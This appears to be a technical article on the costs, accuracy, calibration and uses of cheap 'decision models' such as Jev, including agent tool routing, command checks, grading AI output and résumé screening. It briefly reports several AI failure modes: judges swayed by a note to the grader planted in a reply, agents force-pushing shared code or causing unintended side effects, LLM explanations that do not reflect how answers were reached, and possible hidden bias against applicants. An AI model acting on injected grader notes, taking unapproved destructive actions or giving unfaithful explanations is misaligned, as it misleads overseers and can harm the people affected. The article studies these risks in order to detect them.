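Even badly calibrated probabilities can be useful if the wrong answers tend to have lower ones. A program can then act on part of the answers and withhold the rest, which researchers call selective prediction. Deußer and colleagues ranked the answers in each dataset by Jev's confidence and measured the accuracy of the surest half. The table adds the accuracy of the other half, which follows from their figures, and the cost per thousand answers if an error costs $2 and a review $0.20:

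| Dataset | All answers right | Surest half right | Other half right | Cost of acting on all | Cost of acting on the surest half and reviewing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 (topics in 205 language varieties) | 81.5% | 98.2% | 64.8% | $370 | $118 |
| Banking77 | 79.7% | 96.3% | 63.1% | $406 | $137 |
| ANLI | 73.9% | 86.9% | 60.9% | $522 | $231 |
| Emotion | 58.5% | 73.3% | 43.7% | $830 | $367 |

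Having a person review everything would cost $200. On SIB-200 and Banking77, letting Jev handle the half of the questions it is surest about is clearly cheaper. On Banking77, the other half, which people would review, contains about 91% of the errors. On ANLI and Emotion, Jev's more confident answers are also more often correct, but the surest half still contains so many errors that reviewing everything would be cheaper. A company could act on a smaller share of these answers without review, though at some point the saving would be too small to justify the effort.

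Jev isn't unusual in this respect. When the Bonn team ranked Qwen's answers by the model's confidence, the top half was right 94.5% of the time on Banking77 and 88.0% on ANLI. Gemma's confidence was a much poorer guide, and the top half of its answers was right 63.2% of the time on ANLI.

### Choosing the threshold from examples

A company with labelled examples can try different thresholds and keep the one that works best, even if the probabilities aren't calibrated. Many companies skip this step. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a guide to checking AI systems, Saha (2026) reports seeing people use 0.50 without testing whether it suits their task.

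The Bonn team tried this on four datasets, using 1,000 examples from outside the test to find the threshold with the best F1 for each question. Jev's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on unfair clauses in terms of service, from 0.24 to 0.35 on the 28 emotions, and from 0.72 to 0.83 on messages that try to get around a chatbot's restrictions. The threshold for those messages was 0.85. Most of the new thresholds for emotions were also high, with a median of 0.86, which offsets Jev's tendency to answer yes too often.

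The same method hardly changed the result for toxic messages (0.786 to 0.793). It did not improve the result for the void German contract clauses, because moving the threshold doesn't change Jev's ranking of these clauses, which is poor. Tuning lowered Qwen's F1 on attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions from 0.743 to 0.726, probably because the 1,000 examples included too few such attempts to set the threshold accurately. But it raised Qwen's F1 on the unfair clauses to 0.757, slightly above Jev's.

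F1 doesn't account for the cost of each mistake. A company that can put prices on false alarms and missed cases should instead choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on its examples.

With only about a hundred labels, luck can easily make a threshold look better than it is. Li and colleagues propose a safeguard for programs that pass uncertain questions to a larger model. For each labelled question, they compare the combined system with the larger model working alone. The difference d is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the larger model is right, and 0 otherwise. They accept a threshold if:

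average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labels. The left side is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy, and the condition allows a loss of at most two percentage points. Among the thresholds that meet this condition, they choose the one that sends the fewest questions to the larger model.

In one of their tests, the system with a threshold of 0.90 made two more mistakes than the larger model on 100 labelled questions, an average loss of two points, which seems acceptable. But the standard deviation s was about 0.14, so the cautious estimate was −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.14 / 10 = −0.043, a loss of 4.3 points. They therefore raised the threshold to 0.95. They estimate that, with about 100 labels, using the cautious figure reduces the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

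### The decision hierarchy

Parikh arranges cheap and expensive deciders in what he calls a "decision hierarchy", by analogy with the memory hierarchy in a computer. A processor looks for data first in a small, fast cache, then in the larger main memory, and finally on the disk. Similarly, a support system might first apply plain rules, such as sending every ticket from a certain address to sales. It could then use Jev for the other tickets, passing the uncertain ones to an LLM and the hardest to a person.

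An extra level pays for itself if it settles enough questions that would otherwise go to the next one:

share of questions settled > fee for this level / fee for the next level

At the prices that Li and colleagues measured, asking Jev before GPT-6 pays for itself if Jev settles at least one question in 277. Asking GPT-6 before a person who costs $0.20 per question pays for itself if GPT-6 settles about 6% of the questions. Jev's price is therefore almost never a reason to leave it out. However, the formula assumes that Jev settles questions correctly, so the main risk of using it is that it will make mistakes.

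Because Jev is cheap, the cost of the combined system depends almost entirely on how many questions Jev passes on. If it passes a quarter of them to GPT-6, the system costs about a quarter as much as GPT-6 alone, and if it passes on nine-tenths, the saving is about a tenth. Both happened when Li and colleagues used Jev to grade AI output. The questions Jev passes on also take longer, because the program has to wait for both models.

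An LLM can be wrong too, so asking it is worth less than asking someone who always gets the answer right. Suppose the next level has an error rate of r on the questions it receives. Passing a question on then costs its fee plus r × the cost of an error, and the threshold becomes:

p ≥ 1 − r − fee / cost of an error

If a person costs $0.20 and is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold for a $2 error falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The company has to measure r on the questions that Jev passes on, because these are harder than average. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, GPT-6 was right on 90.0% of all questions but on only 75.0% of those where Jev's top probability was below 0.9. Jev got 67.7% of these right, so paying the extra fee for GPT-6 raised accuracy on them by about seven percentage points.

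The comparison with computer memory is imperfect. A processor always detects when data isn't in the cache and looks further, but a decision model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and then the question never reaches the next level.

In *A 4B model caught every bad answer*, Churchill (2026) used Google's small Gemma 3 model to filter out obviously bad answers before a paid system checked the quality of the rest. Gemma rejected all the bad answers but also half of the good ones, always with a probability of at least 0.95. The paid system never received those good answers, so it couldn't correct the mistakes. Churchill's model wasn't Jev and the test set was small, but any cheap first level can fail like this. A company can detect such mistakes by regularly sending a few of the first level's confident decisions to the next level as well.

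### When to build a classifier instead

A company that makes the same decision repeatedly can add another level by training its own classifier. Raschka argues that such a classifier can match Jev on a narrow task. But building one requires labelled examples and an engineer's time, and Jev's fee is so low that the savings rarely cover the cost of either.

For a company with 10,000 tickets a day, accuracy is a much better reason to build a classifier than price. If labelling a ticket costs $0.20, a thousand labels cost $200, which would buy more than 7.5 million Jev requests at the average request size in the Bonn benchmark. The company would need about two years to use that many. Over those two years, a classifier that made one percentage point fewer errors than Jev would avoid about 75,000 misrouted tickets, saving $150,000 if each costs $2.

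Jev's fee starts to matter at very high volumes. Benchmark Heaven estimates that Laya, which anyone can download and run, costs $0.0029 per thousand decisions, about a fourteenth of Jev's price. The difference is 37 cents a day for 10,000 decisions a day. For a billion decisions a month, it is about $37,000 a month, enough to pay for some engineering. However, Laya was considerably less accurate than Jev in the same ranking.

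Tang and Zheng argue that developers should compare Jev with a conventional classifier if their program does nothing special with uncertain answers, and with a cheap LLM doing the same job if it passes those answers to a stronger model. They also found studies in which the savings shrank or disappeared once the program stored and reused earlier decisions. Looking up an old answer costs even less than calling Jev, so a company whose customers keep sending the same standard messages should do that first.

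## What engineers use decision models for

In most uses of decision models, as with the ticket about the failed payouts, the model reads some text and chooses from a list, and code acts on the choice. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty, Lysandre and colleagues, 2026) introduces the category with a similar ticket, from a customer who has paid twice for a subscription and wants a refund that day. Sorting customer messages is one of the better-tested uses. Islam's test on messages to a bank cost about nine cents, and Jev got roughly four-fifths of them right. For some other uses, the only evidence is a vendor's own figures or a single example.

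### Choosing an agent's next step

An AI agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a booking system. Usually the agent's LLM picks a tool by writing its name. With a decision model, the program instead sends the user's request as the state and the tools, with descriptions, as the options. It then calls the tool with the highest probability, or leaves the choice to the LLM if no tool stands out. A noul can also decide whether the agent should stop or continue.

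In *Decision model benchmark*, Bennett (2026) tested eight decision models on choosing tools and skills for an agent and on two grading tasks. Bennett works for Arize, which sells evaluation tools that can use Jev, so the company benefits from interest in decision models. The leading models were close in accuracy but differed in speed, price and sensitivity to wording. Most of the eight changed their answers when the question was badly worded, so a developer should try several wordings before choosing a model on accuracy alone.

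Decision models also help agents choose what to read. Gubsky (2026), in *A model that cannot say the wrong word*, describes how the agent platform loomcycle reorders search results for its agents. At first, an LLM wrote the new order as a sentence, but it occasionally named a passage that wasn't on the list or wrote a summary instead. Loomcycle replaced it with nimble, a decision model that runs on the customer's own machine. On a test of memory for long conversations, the share of relevant passages that appeared among the first five rose from 0.588 to 0.740, and the process took about a third of the time. These figures come from the vendor, but they agree with the web-search tests in *Beyond Ranking*, where Jev on average ranked passages better than older models did.

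Zinner, who wanted a model that could give coding agents a second opinion, tested whether four of Jev's competitors would decline to choose when a list of possible actions didn't contain a good one. When the right answer was missing, all four chose "none of these" every time. Zinner then offered two ways to decline, "the answer is missing" and "there isn't enough information". The difference matters because an agent should think of new options in the first case and gather facts in the second. All four models were right in the 12 cases with too little information. In the 12 cases where only the answer was missing, Microsoft's model and Clef Flash were right every time, Perplexity's Decider nine times and Clef four times.

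In a related test, Jev and four competitors had to judge whether they had enough information to apply a rule. Jev never answered yes when the information was insufficient, but it answered yes in only 3 of the 120 cases where the information was sufficient. An agent that relied on this answer at a threshold of 0.5 would keep looking for facts it already had. A lower threshold might help, though Jev's scores separated the two kinds of case less well than the competitors' scores did.

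All of these tests evaluate one decision at a time. In the Bonn games, where each move affected the next, Jev repeated useless moves dozens of times, so good results on individual tool choices don't show that it can guide an agent through a long task.

### Checking a command before it runs

A coding agent can delete files or overwrite other people's work, so some developers want a check before each command. The program sends Jev the agent's task and the proposed command, and the options are to run the command, ask a person or block it. For the forced `git push` in the Jevals example, Jev gave 0.50 to asking a person and 0.49 to blocking the command.

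Nearly all the probability is split between the other two answers, either of which would keep the agent from overwriting the shared code unsupervised, and only about 0.01 is left for running the command. A program could therefore look only at the probability of "run" and let a command through when that probability is very high. The check is cheap and quick enough to apply to every command.

One well-chosen command doesn't show how often Jev would let a harmful command through or interrupt the agent for no reason. The closest larger test is *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), a study at the data company Scale AI that looks at finished work. It gave decision models and LLMs the records of 292 tasks that agents had attempted on websites and asked whether the agent had caused unintended side effects. The F1 scores ranged from 6.5% to 35.3% for the decision models and from 27% to 34% for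 the LLMs. Only about 19 of the records contained side effects, so the scores are imprecise, but they are low for every model. Many side effects on a website follow from clicks that look harmless, so they are harder to recognise than the danger of overwriting a shared branch.

### Sorting rows that SQL rules can't sort

Companies query their databases in SQL, which is good at exact conditions, such as finding all orders above $100, but much less useful for deciding whether a job title belongs to sales or engineering. Kerner (2026), in *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*, reports that several database companies now let a query call a decision model for each row. The answers go into a new column, which later queries can filter or count like any other.

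Astronomer, which runs data pipelines for other companies, sorts about 250,000 job titles using an AI function from Snowflake, a database company. In a test on 4,000 titles, Jev took 66 seconds and cost 16 cents, while Snowflake's function would have cost an estimated $11 to $21. At those rates, sorting all 250,000 would cost $10 with Jev and roughly $700 to $1,300 with Snowflake's function. Kerner doesn't report the accuracy of either.

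MotherDuck, another database company, did publish accuracy figures. Jev sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics in 40 seconds for 50 cents and got 89% right. An OpenAI model got 88% right but took nearly 32 minutes, about 48 times as long, and cost $37.58, about 75 times as much.

Decision models can also match records that have no ID in common. The start-up Southbridge AI used Jev to work out which entries in Ohio's campaign finance records referred to the same donor, and had a second model review the uncertain cases. It reports that this cut the cost by 99.56% compared with using a leading LLM for everything.

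Another use is deciding what to do when a step in a data pipeline fails. In Astronomer's planned software, the model reads the error message and classifies the failure. If the program lacks permission to open a file, retrying won't help, so the step fails at once. If the network was down, the program waits briefly and retries.

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest and compare Jev with more expensive AI services. Stephanie Walter, an analyst at HyperFRAME Research, told Kerner that the comparison should also include rules and conventional machine learning, along with the effort of maintaining each.

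### Ordering a news queue

Zinner's newsletter offers that kind of comparison because it already had a way of sorting stories. Its editors can review only a limited number of stories a day and want the important ones near the top, so the scores need to rank stories in the right order but don't have to be calibrated.

Zinner used each method to rank 220 old stories, 79 of which the newsletter's earlier process had marked as important, and counted how many of the 79 landed in the top 110. A random order would put about 40 there. Jev placed 49 and Perplexity's Decider 56, while two scores the newsletter already had on file placed 57 and 64. The score that placed 64 may have used information that the models didn't get.

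In a second test, Zinner ran Jev 1.14 and the newsletter's current scoring rules on the same recovered inputs for 169 stories, 59 of them important. The newsletter kept its rules after they put 50 of the important stories in the 85 available places, compared with 39 for Jev and about 30 expected from random order.

The labels come from the newsletter's own past decisions rather than a fresh review, which somewhat favors the rules. But a ranking that matches its editors' past choices is roughly what the newsletter wants. The existing rules reflect years of those choices, and Jev has no access to them unless someone includes them in the request, so the rules are hard to beat.

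### Standing in for people in economic studies

Economists sometimes simulate how households or workers would respond to a change, and some now use LLMs as the simulated people. LLMs often give the typical human answer, but too consistently. If 60% of people would save a windfall and 40% would spend it, an LLM may choose to save it nearly every time. A decision model returns a probability for each answer, so a simulation can use those probabilities to draw different answers for different people.

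*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models and eight LLMs with real people in three settings. The first was a US survey that asks how households would respond to an unexpected 10% rise or fall in their earnings. The models answered for 1,000 invented people whose age, income, education and other details matched those of real respondents.

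The second setting consisted of economic games. In one, players choose how many of 100 boxes to open and earn money for each, but lose everything if an opened box contains a bomb. The third was a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and a more flexible or less predictable one, at various wages.

The researchers measured how typical a model's answers were and how well their spread matched people's. They measured typicality as the chance that a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random person's answer. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always chooses A gives the more common answer whenever the person chose B or C, which is 50% of the time. One random person's answer is more common than another's only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 31% of the time. A model whose answers never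 vary can therefore score higher than people on this measure, so the spread has to be measured separately.

In all three settings, the four leading decision models (Jev, d1-ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity's Decider) matched the spread of people's answers more closely than the LLMs did. On the spending survey, most LLMs matched it less closely than a baseline that gives every answer the same probability. In the job experiment, the decision models moved gradually from one job to the other as the wage gap changed, as people did, while the LLMs switched abruptly. But every LLM was better than the decision models at giving typical answers on the games, and neither group was consistently better at this on the survey.

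A decision model's probabilities could match the spread of human choices for the wrong reason. If Jev gives 60% to saving and 40% to spending, the split may reflect uncertainty about one person rather than variation across a population. The original experimenters also found that 25% to 30% of real applicants seemed to choose a job at random, but the models showed almost none of this carelessness. The data was public before the models came out, so their training may have included it. Results on new, unpublished surveys would be more convincing.

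The low price of decision models makes much larger simulations possible. Saxena and colleagues estimate that a simulation in which 10,000 people each make 50 decisions would cost $3 to $9 with Perplexity's Decider and $400 to $600 with two of the larger LLMs. The price advantage over cheap LLMs is smaller. Jev cost about half as much as OpenAI's Luna.

### Grading the output of other AI systems

A company that changes its chatbot's instructions needs to know whether the replies got better. People can read a few hundred replies but not a million. Older software can compare each reply with a reference answer by counting shared words, but this fails when a question has many good answers. Many companies therefore use an LLM judge, which takes the question, the reply and the grading criteria and returns a verdict.

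The cost of an LLM judge limits how many replies a company can check. Li and colleagues paid about $12 per thousand verdicts from GPT-6 Astra. At that price, grading a million replies would cost $12,000, and the company would have to pay again for each new version of its chatbot. A budget of $100 buys about 8,200 verdicts from GPT-6 but about 2.3 million from Jev, so most companies could use Jev to grade every conversation instead of the sample they would have to settle for with GPT-6.

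To find out how much accuracy they would lose, Li and colleagues compared Jev 1.13 with 16 other judges on 5,172 judgments. When asked to pick the better reply in 1,500 pairs of chatbot replies, Jev and GPT-6 each agreed with the official label 92.5% of the time. When the judges had to decide whether a source text supported an answer, Jev scored 87.3% and GPT-6 88.4%. But on JudgeBench, which has pairs of replies to hard questions about logic, mathematics, code and specialist knowledge, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%.

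The gap between Jev and GPT-6 depends on whether the judge can see the answer in the text or has to work it out. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality and on whether a chatbot should have refused a request. It was 12.9 points behind on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. On code, both judges were nearly perfect when the bug was visible in the text, but Jev was 21.4 points behind on programming problems where the judge had to trace what the code does.

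A polished style can also mislead Jev. When both replies were written in the same style, it chose the right one 85.4% of the time, but this fell to 76.6% when the wrong reply was the more elaborate one. GPT-6 dropped from 91.8% to 90.1%. No judge was useful for spotting made-up claims in general prose without a source text to check them against. Jev was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance, although it assigned its chosen answers an average probability of 0.91.

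### Changing what the judge has to do

Subramanian tested 14 decision models, including Jev 1.14, and four LLM judges on 11 public benchmarks. The table shows how often some of them picked the better or best reply. In one column, the decision models also had a reference answer that GPT-5.6 wrote after reasoning about the question.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench with a reference answer | Following instructions (LLMBar) | Best of four replies |
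|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| Perplexity Decider 1.2 | 81.1% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | – | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | – | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | – | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | – | 91.4% | 88.5% |

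The strongest decision models can thus replace a leading LLM that answers without reasoning, and they are better than a cheap one such as Haiku. They fall short on JudgeBench because they do not reason. An experiment with small models supports this explanation. Qwen3.5-4B, an LLM the same size as Kev-4B and from the same family as Kev's base model, scored about the same as Kev when it did not reason and 84.0% when it did. But reasoning took it a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.70 seconds for Kev.

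A reference answer removes most of the gap because the decision model only has to check whether a reply agrees with the reference, rather than solve the problem itself. An LLM still has to solve the problem to produce the reference, so the saving depends on how many replies share it. With a single pair of replies per question, the method cost $4.47 per thousand verdicts with Kev, almost all of it for the references, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 when it judged the pairs itself. For 16 replies to the same question, one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6.

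Companies often have an LLM write sixteen replies to one question, either to train it or to keep the best reply. On questions with one correct answer, Jev with a reference put a correct reply first 90.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.6 with reasoning (91.2%). Using a reference works badly when a question has no single correct answer. On the best-of-four test, which has many such questions, the reference lowered Jev's score from 81.7% to 75.4%.

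Engineers can also split the verdict into a checklist of small yes/no questions, which is similar to what TypeSafe advises. Doing so raised the scores of several weaker models considerably, by up to 17 points, but made no clear difference for Jev.

Long texts remain a weakness. On conversations and documents of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, Jev chose the better reply 70.8% of the time, compared with more than 81% for GPT-5.6. Haiku and Opus did no better than Jev, so the problem isn't limited to decision models. Subramanian also found that a note to the grader within a reply can sway some decision models, including Jev.

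Companies also want to grade an agent's whole record of actions. On the 292 website tasks, Jev usually gave successful attempts a higher probability than failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.933 for Opus. At a threshold of 0.5, 87.5% of the attempts it called successful had succeeded, but it recognised only 53.3% of the successes. A company that used this threshold would greatly underestimate its agent's success rate.

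### Accepting the confident verdicts

Li and colleagues tested Jev as a first judge that passes its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. Jev judged each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and the program averaged the probabilities. If the top probability was at least 0.9, the program accepted Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair on its own. The researchers set this threshold before looking at the 1,610 test pairs.

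They then ran the system live on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard questions, with stricter thresholds chosen from 100 labelled pairs for each set:

| Test | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Pairs passed on | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
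| New set of hard questions, live (400 pairs) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| More JudgeBench pairs, live (170 pairs) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

Over the 1,610 pairs in the first two rows, the combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its fee. In the live test, it was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 at 75.5% of the fee. The system saves much more on easy material than on hard material, where Jev rightly passes most of the pairs to GPT-6.

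The small gain over GPT-6 is less certain than the saving. It comes from pairs on which Jev was confident and matched the official label while GPT-6 didn't, and some of those labels are doubtful. A member of the team reviewed 29 of the ordinary pairs on which the two models disagreed, without seeing the labels or the verdicts, and agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, are more doubtful that such a combination can raise accuracy. They gave Jev, Perplexity's Decider and three fast LLMs the same criteria for chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, learners' essays and several other kinds of text. Across all comparisons, the LLMs cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Yet in each set of 27 comparisons, each decision model was clearly less accurate than an LLM at most six times.

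But the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong and very confident, the LLMs gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, while independent errors would have coincided about half the time. Passing a question to a second judge can't correct an error that both make. Even with the best possible thresholds, chosen using the correct answers, a system that began with Jev was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

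The two studies are consistent if reasoning helps more with some kinds of question than others. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors, because reasoning reveals which solution to a puzzle is right. Reasoning helps much less with a question such as how well a learner's essay flows, where human raters' standards determine the right answer. On the essays, Jev gave the same level as the raters only 13.4% of the time, and two of the three LLMs were hardly better. Individual raters matched the average of the others 51.4% of the time.

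Jev and the LLMs also gave lower ratings than human raters did on most of the tests with rating scales, and they agreed with one another more than with the raters. A company that wants to replace an LLM judge with Jev therefore has to compare both with human raters, because agreement between the two doesn't show that Jev is a good judge. On one set of chatbot replies, a program that always gave the same rating would have matched the raters 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the LLMs did.

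Jev did better on yes/no criteria, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a required point. All but one of its clear leads over the LLMs were on tests of this kind.

### Testing a judge on real conversations

Saha and Hamel Husain, who teaches courses on evaluating AI systems, also recommend pass/fail questions, because a team must then define exactly what counts as a failure. Saha and Husain tested six decision models on 100 traces (records of conversations and actions) from an AI agent that helps people rent apartments. People had already marked which traces contained an error, such as a failed booking or a missed handover to staff. Each model returned the probability that a trace contained an error.

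For an automatic alarm, Husain and Saha wanted at least 80% precision and 80% recall, so that most alarms are real and most failures set one off. Only Perplexity's Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's decision model could reach both at some threshold, while Jev, d1 and Clef Flash could not. With 100 traces, a few verdicts can change whether a model meets both targets, so this is weak evidence about which model is best in general. It does show that Jev, the most famous decision model, may not be good enough for a particular job.

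Husain and Saha suggest checking whether a threshold also works on new traces by dividing the labelled traces into five groups. The engineer chooses the threshold on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been used for testing.

### How engineers divide the work

In *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, Daly proposes that AI coding agents use code for what the developer knows, retrieval for what the team has learned, a decision model for judgement, and an LLM for reasoning.

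Daly's example is a proposed change that makes a website check the data people send it. Ordinary code can check whether the change uses only approved libraries and passes all the tests. Retrieval, which means searching stored documents, finds the team's rules for checking data. The decision model then judges whether the tests cover the kinds of bad input that the requirements list. If the change conflicts with the team's usual practice, an LLM investigates or a person reviews it.

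Code alone can't judge whether a required test is missing, because a missing test can't fail. Daly wrote two versions of a small sign-up page, one without the required test for malformed email addresses, and both passed every test they contained. With a cheap model, an agent can check for such gaps after every significant change, while it still has time to fill them, instead of once at the end. Daly's 23 trial requests to Jev cost about a tenth of a cent in total.

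In the trial, Jev made the same decision each time Daly repeated a request, but its confidence on one request ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 across three runs. Daly's code sent anything below 0.80 for review, so one run only just avoided it. A rule with a fixed threshold will occasionally treat the same change differently on different days.

Pavan Pothukuchi, Snowflake's head of AI platform, described an order similar to Kerner's. He said plain SQL should do whatever it can, because it is cheaper and a developer can tell exactly what it does. A decision model should handle judgements over thousands or millions of rows, and only the hard cases should go to an LLM.

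The same advice also covers when not to use a decision model. Pothukuchi would use an LLM for summaries, for pulling information out of a text when the possible answers aren't known in advance, and for reasoning in several steps. According to Zinner's newsletter, a company with rules that already work should test a decision model against them before replacing them. Molas recommends Jev mainly to people who have no labelled data. A company with labelled data can train a classifier for a narrow task, or at least use the labels to correct Jev's probabilities.

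The same kind of request that sorts news stories can also rank job applicants, where a mistake does more harm. Li and colleagues argue against letting any automated judge make a decision with serious consequences on its own, because they found confident errors, especially on well-written wrong answers.

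## Answers without reasons, and the risk of hidden bias

When Jev marks a message as spam, it gives a probability but no explanation, so the user can't tell whether the sender's address, a link or a single word made the difference. Willison sees this as a step back towards black-box machine learning. Jev can't justify its answer when asked, as an LLM can, though the LLM's justification may be wrong.

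Willison worries most about bias. The number could reflect prejudices that Jev picked up in training, and outsiders can't look for them in the training data because TypeSafe hasn't disclosed it. On 21 September, Willison wrote that he hoped nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants, but somebody already had. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites the recruitment software company Recruitly, which wrote on 18 September about using a decision model in production. On 29 September, the programming site freeCodeCamp published a tutorial on the same use, Shah's *How to Build an AI Résumé Screening Tool* (2026). Such a tool appeals to teams like Shah's, which gets 300 to 400 résumés in a week for an engineering job and would need about eleven hours to read them at two minutes each.

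In a small test, Willison also asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cupertino, the wealthy home of Apple, ranked first. East Palo Alto, a much poorer city where most residents are Latino, ranked last. The result looks suspicious but shows very little, because the cities differ in income, ethnicity, schools, crime and much else, and their order can't show which of these mattered. "Good" is also vague, and a different wording might have produced a different order.

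### What an LLM's explanation is worth

An LLM that gave an applicant a low rating because of their name could attribute the rating to a lack of experience, and the explanation would sound sensible. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) cites earlier research in which LLMs' explanations seemed plausible to people but didn't reflect how the models had reached their answers. A false explanation can be worse than none if it persuades a recruiter not to look into the rating further.

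Written reasons are still useful because a person can check the facts in them. If an LLM rejects an applicant for having no management experience and the CV lists five years of it, the recruiter can spot the mistake at once. If Jev returns 0.31, the recruiter has to read the whole CV to find out whether anything went wrong.

### Changing one detail at a time

A developer can also find out what affects an answer by changing one detail of the state and sending the request again. Suppose a program asks Jev whether an applicant meets the requirements for a job. It offers an interview if the probability is at least 0.80 and otherwise leaves the CV for a person to read. The developer changes only the name:

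| Name on the CV | Probability | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Walsh | 0.83 | Offers an interview |
| Mei Chen | 0.77 | Leaves the CV for a person |

The names are invented, and the probabilities come from a customer-service example by Imperatrice and colleagues. Jev's preferred answer is "yes" in both cases, so a test that compared only the preferred answers would miss the difference.

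One pair of requests is weak evidence of bias. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the developer should send each version several times. If the first version always gets between 0.82 and 0.84, random variation is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap could still be specific to these two names or this CV, so the developer needs to test more names and more CVs. Testing 20 names from each of two groups on 100 CVs, with each combination sent ten times, takes 40,000 requests.

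Jev's low price makes this affordable. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of hiring, puts the cost of a thousand such requests at $0.14 with Jev and $9.65 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At those rates, the whole test would cost $5.60 with Jev and $386 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The developer should also add neutral text as a comparison, because any added text may change the answer. For example, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested decision models as judges and found that adding a sentence that gave an AI assistant an identity, such as being Black or Muslim, changed the verdicts no more than adding a neutral note did. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show the models treat these groups fairly, since real texts usually reveal identity through names, dialect or topic.

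If the developer has no particular detail in mind, a program can delete each word in turn and record how far the probability drops. More thorough methods delete many combinations of words. Delaunay tested up to 512 combinations per text on seven open decision models, not including Jev. For five of them, a full analysis of one text took 13 to 54 seconds on a single graphics card. An LLM that reasoned in writing took 18 to 29 seconds per answer, so the same analysis would have taken about three to four hours. With Jev, 512 requests of the average length in the Bonn benchmark would cost about 1.4 cents.

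Deleting words to see which ones matter can miss important ones. If a message contains two clear signs of spam, removing either one hardly changes the probability because the other is still there. In an example from Delaunay, the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, although the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8. Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities made it easier to find pairs of words where either word alone was enough, but harder to find pairs where both were necessary.

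A score for each word can also be a poor summary of the model's behavior. On one set of yes/no questions, adding up the words' separate effects explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical text's probabilities. These scores can suggest what to test next, but they don't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### Splitting the decision into narrower questions

A program can make a decision easier to examine by asking about its parts and storing the answers. Ul Haq and colleagues used seven questions about each CV, such as how many of the required skills it mentions and how the applicant's seniority compares with the job's. After converting each answer to a number from 0 to 1, their code calculated:

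match score = 100 × sum of (weight × answer) / sum of weights

Required skills had a weight of 30, relevant experience 25, seniority 15, knowledge of the field 10, preferred skills 10, education 5, and evidence of similar work 5. Two yes/no questions checked whether the job description mentioned preferred skills or education, and the code left out either part if the description didn't mention it.

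Suppose Jev rates an applicant's seniority as level 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. If all seven questions count, the applicant gets 5 of the 15 points for seniority. A recruiter can see in the log that the applicant lost 10 points on this answer and check the answer against the CV.

The log still doesn't show why Jev chose level 1, and each answer can be biased. If an applicant's name lowered the seniority answer by a tenth of a level, the applicant would lose half a point. Asking how many required skills a CV mentions probably allows less prejudice than asking whether someone is a good candidate, but only a test can show how much prejudice remains.

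### Testing Jev on job applicants

Ul Haq and colleagues, from the Italian company Amajor and universities in Padua and Trento, compared Jev 1.13.0, the open decision model Laya, and OpenAI's LLMs GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. All four answered the same questions about the same CVs. The LLMs could reason before answering but were asked to return only numbers. The questions included no instruction to ignore name, gender or age.

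To find out how well the models recognise suitable candidates, the team used 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions from a public dataset. The dataset's labels made 902 of the pairs suitable and 857 unsuitable. The researchers chose each model's threshold using 50 other job descriptions:

| Model | AUROC | Suitable candidates accepted | Unsuitable candidates rejected | Median time | Cost per 1,000 CVs |
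|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.632 | 57% | 61% | 0.30 s | $0.14 |
| Laya | 0.520 | 59% | 45% | 0.96 s | No fee (run locally) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 58% | 64% | 9.91 s | $0.73 |
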